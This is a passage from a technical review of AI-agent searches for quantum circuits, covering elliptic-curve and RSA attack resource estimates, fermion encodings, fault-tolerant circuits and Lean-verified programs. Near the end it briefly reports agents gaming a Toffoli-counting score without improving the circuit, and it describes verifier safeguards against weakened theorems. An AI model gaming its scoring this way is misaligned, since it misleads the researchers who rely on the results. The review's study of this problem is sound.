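### The designs Claude's circuit competes with

Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, keeps the record and uses it to divide and multiply. The circuit runs a version of Euclid's algorithm on a number x, which turns x into a list of the branches taken, and then applies the same branches to a second number, y. In the divsteps example, starting the companion numbers at 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1 would give 3/5 instead of 1/5, so the circuit divides without a separate multiplication. Reading the list in reverse order multiplies by x. A point addition needs one such division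 and one such multiplication, which together account for about 90% of its Toffoli gates.

This method came from work on the decoder. Google's researchers had used it for polynomials in a paper on DQI, four months before they announced their hidden elliptic-curve circuits. Gidney, one of them, writes on his blog that anyone could have worked out the secret by reading the team's earlier papers. Schrottenloher did much the same, and published circuits with 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffolis than Google's limits but about 1.5% more qubits.

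Schrottenloher's algorithm needs about 400 rounds, compared with 533 for Claude's divsteps, but each round has to compare two long numbers. The circuit checks only their top 40 to 50 bits, which is almost always enough. It also relies on the prime for Bitcoin's curve being just below 2^256, which makes remainders easy to compute. For an arbitrary prime of the same length, it would need about 50% more Toffolis.

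Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, instead try to use as few qubits as possible. Their inversion circuit tracks the current lengths of its numbers and shifts them so that the arithmetic acts on the right bits. This saves a lot of space, but the circuit has to do the tracking and shifting in superposition at every step, much like the decoder with its pointers. It also includes every step that the worst-case input could need.

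### What "17 times fewer gates" means

The table compares point additions on a 256-bit curve. The Toffoli count for Luo and colleagues is approximate, and so is their product.

| Circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Toffoli–qubit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 70 million | 838 | 58.7 billion |
| Claude | 4,006,673 | 935 | 3.75 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 2.39 million | 1,192 | 2.85 billion |
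| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1.86 million | 1,446 | 2.70 billion |

The factor of 17 comes from comparing Claude's circuit with the one by Luo and colleagues (70 million divided by 4 million is about 17.5). Claude's circuit uses 12% more qubits, so its product is lower by a factor of nearly 16. That is a large improvement for a machine with only about a thousand logical qubits.

The headline of Antipov's article is wrong to say that Claude cut the resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of 17. Four months earlier, Schrottenloher had published a circuit with less than half as many Toffolis as Claude's. That circuit needs 55% more qubits than Claude's, but it still has the lowest product of qubits and Toffolis of the three designs. This product guided Claude's search, and Claude's circuit scores 39% worse on it than Schrottenloher's.

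Other circuits beat Schrottenloher's by this measure. The ecdsa.fail contest had already produced circuits with products below 1.3 billion, and the newsletter quantumzeitgeist reports a circuit from the company WarpSpeed with 993,181 Toffolis and 1,205 qubits. Its product is 1.20 billion, less than a third of Claude's. WarpSpeed supports these figures with a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did.

Which circuit is preferable depends on how scarce qubits are. One way to score them is to multiply the Toffoli count by some power of the number of qubits. If qubits were squared, as in Google's decoder benchmark, Claude's circuit would beat the Schrottenloher version with fewer gates but narrowly lose to the one with fewer qubits. To beat WarpSpeed's circuit, it would need a power of about 5.5. No realistic score weights qubits that heavily, but a hard limit on qubits could still favor Claude's circuit,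 which would fit on a machine with 1,000 logical qubits while WarpSpeed's would not.

The same trade-off applies to the complete attack, which includes 28 point additions and their table lookups, and these need 16 more qubits. Claude's circuit would take about 118 million Toffolis on roughly 950 qubits, Schrottenloher's fastest version 58 million on about 1,460, and the circuit by Luo and colleagues almost 2 billion on about 850.

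The evidence supports Gu and colleagues' claim that Claude's design offers a better trade-off for this task. The design falls in what was a wide gap between the very compact circuits and the fast ones.

### What the tests and the Lean proof establish

If a point-addition circuit fails 20 of 100,000 random tests, the most Claude's evaluator allows, its true failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Schrottenloher's circuits passed all 10,000 of their random tests, which gives nearly the same bound. However, Schrottenloher's tests replaced exact components such as adders with ordinary functions instead of simulating every gate, so they couldn't reveal a wiring mistake inside an adder.

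If wrong values are lost, a failure rate of 0.02% per addition adds up to about 0.6% over a run of Shor's algorithm. The general bound on trace distance, however, allows an error of up to 0.79.

Some of the permitted failures are deliberate. According to 林, the documentation for the Lean proof gives 590 rounds as the worst case for divsteps, while the circuit runs only 533 and fails on the few inputs that need more. (Bernstein and Yang's original bound for 256-bit numbers is 741. A later variant starts δ at ½ instead of 1 and needs about a fifth fewer rounds, which fits the figure of 590.) Stopping early cuts the number of rounds by just under 10%. The circuit by Luo and colleagues covers the worst case and Claude's doesn't, but that difference explains only a small part of the factor of 17.

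The proof covers the bound of 590 rounds and the mathematics of branch recovery. Random tests check these parts least well, because a recovery formula could be right for almost every number and still be wrong for some. According to the documentation, the proof doesn't cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts. The circuit stops at 533 rounds, so the 590-round bound doesn't guarantee that it finishes the computation, and the number of inputs that need more rounds has to be measured.

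If the formula were turned into gates incorrectly, the circuit would therefore be wrong even though the Lean proof was valid. The random tests should catch such a mistake if it affects more than a few inputs in 10,000. To rule out rarer errors, someone would have to prove the circuit itself correct, as Sharma and Lau did for the integer arithmetic in their much smaller autocallable circuit.

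## Other language-model searches, and tests against specialized optimizers

Gu and colleagues compared Claude's circuits with published designs, so their results don't show how a specialized optimizer would have done on the same tasks. Crichigno and Flammia come closer to a direct comparison. They gave coding agents built on Claude three problems that arise in preparing simulations for quantum hardware, and checked every solution exactly. Between late August and early October 2026, the agents produced 19 accepted programs. Each came with source code and notes, so later agents could build on it.

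| Problem | Largest size | Rival | Rival's result | Agents' best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding electrons in qubits | 225 lattice sites | Published figures from a specialized optimizer | Total weight of about 14,000 | 10,749 |
| Moving qubits next to each other | 64 qubits | Standard swap network | 2,016 SWAP gates | About 540 |
| Building circuits from CNOTs and rotations | 8 qubits | Naive construction | 46 or 73 CNOTs | 23 or 25 |

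### How strong the rivals were

The encoding problem exists because swapping two electrons puts a minus sign on their state, while swapping two qubits doesn't. An encoding reproduces the sign with strings of X, Y and Z gates. X flips a bit, Z flips the sign of the 1 part, and Y does both. Each term in the energy formula becomes one of these strings, and a string's weight is the number of qubits it acts on. The lower the total weight, the less computation the simulation takes.

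The agents made most of their progress with a move that always produces a valid encoding. The program picks a string P and multiplies it into every string whose product with P changes sign when the order is reversed. For example, if a term has Z on two qubits and P has X on the first and Z on the second, their product has Y on the first and nothing on the second, so the term's weight falls from two to one. The move also changes other terms, so the program looks for moves that lower the total weight.

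The agents' encodings have 15% to 23% less weight than the best published results from an optimizer by Chiew and colleagues, which treats the ordering of lattice sites as a quadratic assignment problem. The 23% reduction is on the largest lattice. But Crichigno and Flammia didn't rerun the optimizer, and simple methods can beat some of its published results. On a nine-site lattice, the optimizer gives a weight of 237 for the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding, while an exhaustive search found an ordering with a weight of 201. On the largest lattice, a standard tree-shaped encoding has a weight of 12,020 without any search. The agents improved on that by 11%, which is a fairer measure of their contribution than the 23%.

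The swap network is a weaker baseline because it brings every pair of qubits together once, even pairs that never need to interact. Before any agent started, Crichigno and Flammia found that a simple greedy rule already beat it on every instance, so the 73% reduction is weak evidence of the agents' ability. The best program also matched the known optimum on three small instances, which is stronger evidence. On the 64-qubit grid, its result is within a factor of 3.7 of a lower bound, and nobody knows how close to that bound a solution can get.

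In the third problem, the circuit has to apply rotations to given parities of its input bits and, in some cases, also finish with a given rearrangement of those parities. The naive construction builds each parity with CNOTs, rotates it and then undoes the CNOTs. The agent's program looks for one sequence of CNOTs that produces every needed parity at some point. It also uses the fact that different lists of parities can perform the same operation, and it worked out exactly when they do. The same algebra underlies AlphaTensor-Quantum's signature tensor, except that here the Clifford gates are kept. On eight qubits, each target has 2^629 equivalent lists.

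The agent's eight-qubit circuits used 50% to 66% fewer CNOTs than the naive construction, and exhaustive search showed that its circuits with up to four qubits are optimal. However, the naive construction never shares work between parities, and researchers have studied better methods for years. The winning program also stores a finished circuit for each target, so it can't optimize circuits for new targets.

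### AlphaTensor-Quantum and FastTODD

None of these problems is scored by T-gate count, and Crichigno and Flammia didn't run AlphaTensor-Quantum or FastTODD. The closest comparison is VarTODD, the version of FastTODD in which a language model wrote the code that selects edits. It beat both AlphaTensor-Quantum and FastTODD on several of the benchmark circuits.

VarTODD shows that a language model can improve a specialized optimizer by changing its internals. Every edit available to VarTODD preserves the tensor, so the paper doesn't test an agent like Claude, which replaces the whole circuit.

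The reverse experiment would give FastTODD a circuit that an agent has already designed. Claude's circuits contain many Toffolis, so some of their T gates may well cancel. But FastTODD needs an ancilla for each internal Hadamard, so a lower T-count could come with a worse Toffoli–qubit product, as it did for AlphaTensor-Quantum on the ten-control NOT gate.

### What the model contributes

An agent's result depends on the model, the search loop, the evaluator and what the researchers put into the task. The fixed-template test by Sharma and Lau only partly separates the effects of these factors. It suggests that the saving needed a new design, but a program that searched over designs without a language model might also have found one.

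### Circuits that survive faults

Lahiri and Marquardt (2026), in *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, applied a similar search one level down, to the physical qubits that make up a logical qubit. Marquardt also co-wrote the independent test of AlphaTensor-Quantum's code. The circuits prepare logical states, carry out logical gates and convert data from one error-correcting code to another. They consist of Clifford gates and measurements, so an ordinary computer can check them exactly. They are difficult to design because errors spread. If a bit flips by mistake on the control of a CNOT, the gate also flips the target, so one fault causes two errors.

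The language model writes a Python program that builds the circuit, and a verifier tests it:

1. It checks that the circuit reaches its target for every combination of measurement results.
2. It inserts faults, such as a stray X after a gate or a wrong measurement result. If the code can correct two errors, the verifier tries every single fault and every pair.
3. It follows each set of faults to the end of the circuit. One fault may leave an error on at most one data qubit, and two faults on at most two, unless a measurement reveals that something went wrong.

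For state preparation, the search first tries to eliminate harmful faults that no measurement reveals, then to shorten the circuit. A quantum computer can discard a badly prepared state and start again, but it can't do this halfway through a long calculation, so circuits for logical gates have to provide enough information to correct the error.

The search found circuits that passed this check for every kind of task Lahiri and Marquardt tried. Earlier automated methods, including reinforcement learning, had been limited to codes that correct at most two errors and hadn't designed logical gates or longer routines. Lahiri and Marquardt also say reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more circuit simulations. That comparison somewhat favors the language model, because it leaves out the computing used to train the model and generate each proposal.

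### Software for today's machines

Language-model searches have also helped on machines without error correction, where the aim is to reduce noise. According to Google DeepMind (2026), circuits proposed by its AlphaEvolve system for molecular simulations on Google's Willow processor had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Quantum Software Automation*, worked on the software around the circuits. Their evolved program for choosing which users' circuits should share a processor used IBM's hardware 4.2% to 9.5% more fully than the best handmade scheduler and raised the accuracy of the results by 15% to 20%. On a second task, error mitigation, the evolved program cut the time required by at least 96.8% with similar or better accuracy. The searches took 11.3 hours and $6.90 in model fees.

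Wan and colleagues also found that sampled tests can be unreliable. In one trial, the winning program scored 0.36 on the random sample of circuits that guided the search but −0.08 on the full set. In response, they drew the tests from the circuit size on which earlier programs had done worst.

### Factoring with under a billion Toffolis

While Gu and colleagues redesigned components, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis via LLM-Driven Verifiable Quantum Compilation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the whole modular exponentiation in Shor's algorithm, the step that requires most of the resources for factoring a 2,048-bit number. The paper uses Gu and colleagues' circuit format and extends the kind of simulation that Google's test program performs.

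They started from a 2025 design by Gidney that avoids arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers by working with their remainders after division by many small primes. For instance, 52 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. A circuit can calculate with one remainder at a time and reuse the same qubits for the next. This saves qubits but takes many gates, because Gidney's circuit repeats a table lookup for each of roughly 20,000 primes.

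The new design saves the most by sharing each lookup among up to 24 primes. The primes use the same bits of the exponent as the address, so the circuit decodes the address only once per batch. Other changes made such large batches practical. For example, ordinary long division subtracts at each step and adds the number back if the result is negative, which takes two adders in a quantum circuit. The new circuit keeps the negative result and adds at the next step instead. This change and some further simplifications reduce one stage from 504 to 238 Toffolis per prime.

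In the main version of the circuit, all the changes together reduce the number of Toffoli gates per prime from 12,424 to 9,771. For 19,878 primes and five successful runs, the total is about 971 million Toffoli gates, plus an allowance for failed runs.

| Design | Qubits | Toffolis | Toffoli–qubit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width arithmetic | About 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 16.7 trillion |
| Gidney (2025), version with the lowest product | 1,691 | 4.71 billion | 7.96 trillion |
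| Sharma and Lau's factoring circuit | 1,806 | 2.55 billion | 4.60 trillion |
| Li and colleagues | 2,433 | 0.978 billion | 2.38 trillion |

The figure of 0.978 billion follows Gidney's convention for counting the gates in an adder. Counting every gate in the finished circuit gives 1.001 billion, and by that stricter count the total drops below a billion only at 2,485 qubits. Li and colleagues also offer versions with fewer qubits, down to 1,306, so the gain doesn't depend on a larger machine. Sharma and Lau used the same central idea at around the same time, sharing lookups in batches of up to eight.

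One of the new circuit's savings comes from storing certain sums in 26 bits, where Gidney used about 32. Very rarely, a sum doesn't fit. Random testing would be a poor check on this, because it would take billions of runs to produce a single overflow. Li and colleagues instead bounded how often overflows happen by going through every table entry for every prime. The bound is below three in 10 billion, which limits the trace distance for one run to about 0.00003 by the 2√ε rule. They also simulated representative circuits, covering all of the primes, to look for wiring mistakes.

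### Proving circuits correct as part of the search

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI went further and required a proof for every design they accepted. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of Gemini 4 agents that write quantum programs in Lean. The agents must prove that each program does its task and stays within a stated resource limit.

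A correctness theorem states that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds after it. For a circuit that computes a function, the ancillas must start at 0, and at the end the output must be accurate enough and the ancillas must be 0 again. The proof works backwards from the final condition to the start of the program. For example, if a qubit has to end at 1 and the last gate is a NOT on that qubit, the qubit has to be 0 just before the gate. The theorem covers every allowed input, including superpositions, and every measurement result.

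A search goes as follows:

1. Researchers write the theorems in Lean and leave blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs.
2. Teams of agents fill in the blanks, using Lean's error messages to correct their work. They can run simulations and numerical optimizers along the way.
3. A separate verifier checks each submission against a frozen copy of the task, so an agent can't succeed by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption.
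4. Teams post verified programs and notes on failed ideas to a shared wiki. Every four hours, they also discuss unproved ideas in an online conference.

The exchange between teams seems to have mattered. Once both the wiki and the conferences were running, ideas from other teams accounted for an average of 39% of the savings on the three scientific tasks, with a range of 13% to 63%.

The score multiplies the number of T gates by the number of qubits, with each Toffoli counted as four T gates.

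| Task | Baseline | New program | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | 290 |
| Slowing of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 |
| Light-driven motion of a molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.22 |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.49 |

The arcsine factor is by far the largest, but its baseline dates from 2018. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a newer circuit for square roots, which also serves as a baseline in Google's Kaggle competition, could reduce the resources the arcsine baseline needs to as little as a third. The factor would then be about 100. However, the 2018 circuit is less accurate than the new arcsine circuit. As with the large factors in Gu and colleagues' study, the task is to evaluate one function at one precision.

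Proof also contributed little to this result. The agents first searched among kickmix circuits, which they could test in seconds, and got down to 4,884 T gates on 102 qubits, about 217 times better than the baseline. After switching to Lean, they reached 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits with a circuit that a kickmix simulator could still have tested. Only the last step, to 3,698 T gates, needed gates that the simulator can't handle.

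That step changed how the circuit looks up coefficients. Each bit of a coefficient is the XOR of several ANDs, and computing an AND takes four T gates. The new circuit puts the coefficient's qubit in superposition, writes the ANDs into its phase and then converts the phase back into a bit. Seven ANDs take 16 T gates this way instead of 28. So a method with more gates to choose from can improve even a heavily optimized circuit from a kickmix search.

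### Savings that rely on physics

The fusion task better demonstrates what proof makes possible. The program simulates a helium nucleus passing through hydrogen, with 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. It repeats one basic step millions of times, and the number of repetitions grows with a bound on how strongly the particles can interact. The baseline's bound covers every state the qubits can represent, including impossible ones with many electrons at the same point.

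Electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, which here allows at most two at any grid point. The agents used the function cos(πn/2), where n is the number of electrons at a point. For n = 0, 1 and 2 it equals 1, 0 and −1, the same as 1 − n, so it gives the right interaction up to a constant. For larger n it is wrong, but it never exceeds 1 in size, so the impossible states no longer raise the bound. This change accounts for most of the reduction. The final program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step uses 42% more T gates. It also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

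An exact rewriting optimizer couldn't have found this saving, because the new circuit acts differently from the old one on states that electrons never occupy, as a theorem in the Lean proof shows. Tests couldn't have confirmed the result, because the simulation isn't a kickmix circuit and has thousands of qubits.

In the cytochrome task, most of the saving came from a different way of storing a choice. Binary storage can number eight options with three qubits, while a one-hot register uses eight qubits, with a 1 only in the position of the chosen option. The one-hot register lets the circuit read off table values with CNOTs, which take few resources. Earlier researchers had found a one-hot design slightly worse because of its extra qubits and had suggested mixing the two methods. The agents worked out a mixture that needs 333 qubits, compared with 481 for the baseline. Like the idea of mixing,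 several of the techniques in the molecular simulation came from people.

For these last two tasks, Shirobokov and colleagues first strengthened the published baselines with later improvements from the literature. This lowered the molecular baseline by about a quarter and roughly halved the cytochrome baseline. Against the original estimates, the reductions would have been factors of about 11 and 5.

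The fifth task was a version of Grover's search algorithm in which the machine can check many items at once. The new programs reduce the number of rounds needed by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one marked item and up to 2.57 for finding all of them. For the second case, the researchers worked out part of the baseline themselves, because the published method doesn't specify its final stage precisely. The score counts only rounds of checking and ignores all other gates. Still, the theorem holds for every sufficiently large list, which tests could not establish.

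### The human work behind the proofs

The researchers built the Lean library that defines quantum programs, the rules for reasoning about them and the way to count gates. They wrote the reasoning rules from scratch because Lean's existing tools for verifying programs assume a mathematical structure that conditions on quantum states don't have. They also chose the problems, constructed the baselines and wrote the specifications. During the searches, they gave the agents only general instructions to optimize.

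A specification can contain loopholes even when the proofs are correct. In one case, agents lowered a score by exploiting how it counted Toffolis, without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to revise the task. If the cytochrome task had asked only for the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by returning the right number as a constant. The researchers therefore required one circuit to work for every energy level in a range, which no constant can do.

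The specification also limits what the agents can find. For cytochrome, it fixes the mathematical description of how the electrons interact, which excludes the kind of change behind most of FeMoco's reductions. To match the baseline for the molecule, it requires the right answer even on impossible states, which rules out tricks like the one in the fusion program.

A proved program is also not always a complete list of gates. The molecular simulation uses more than three million rotations with specific angles. The proof shows that suitable angles exist and how many T gates the rotations need, but nobody has calculated the angles yet. The same is true of the simulation's baseline.

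The fusion program uses about 106 billion T gates per run and has to run 500 times. Of the three scientific programs, only the cytochrome program, with 1.3 billion T gates, is close to what Shirobokov and colleagues expect from medium-term machines.
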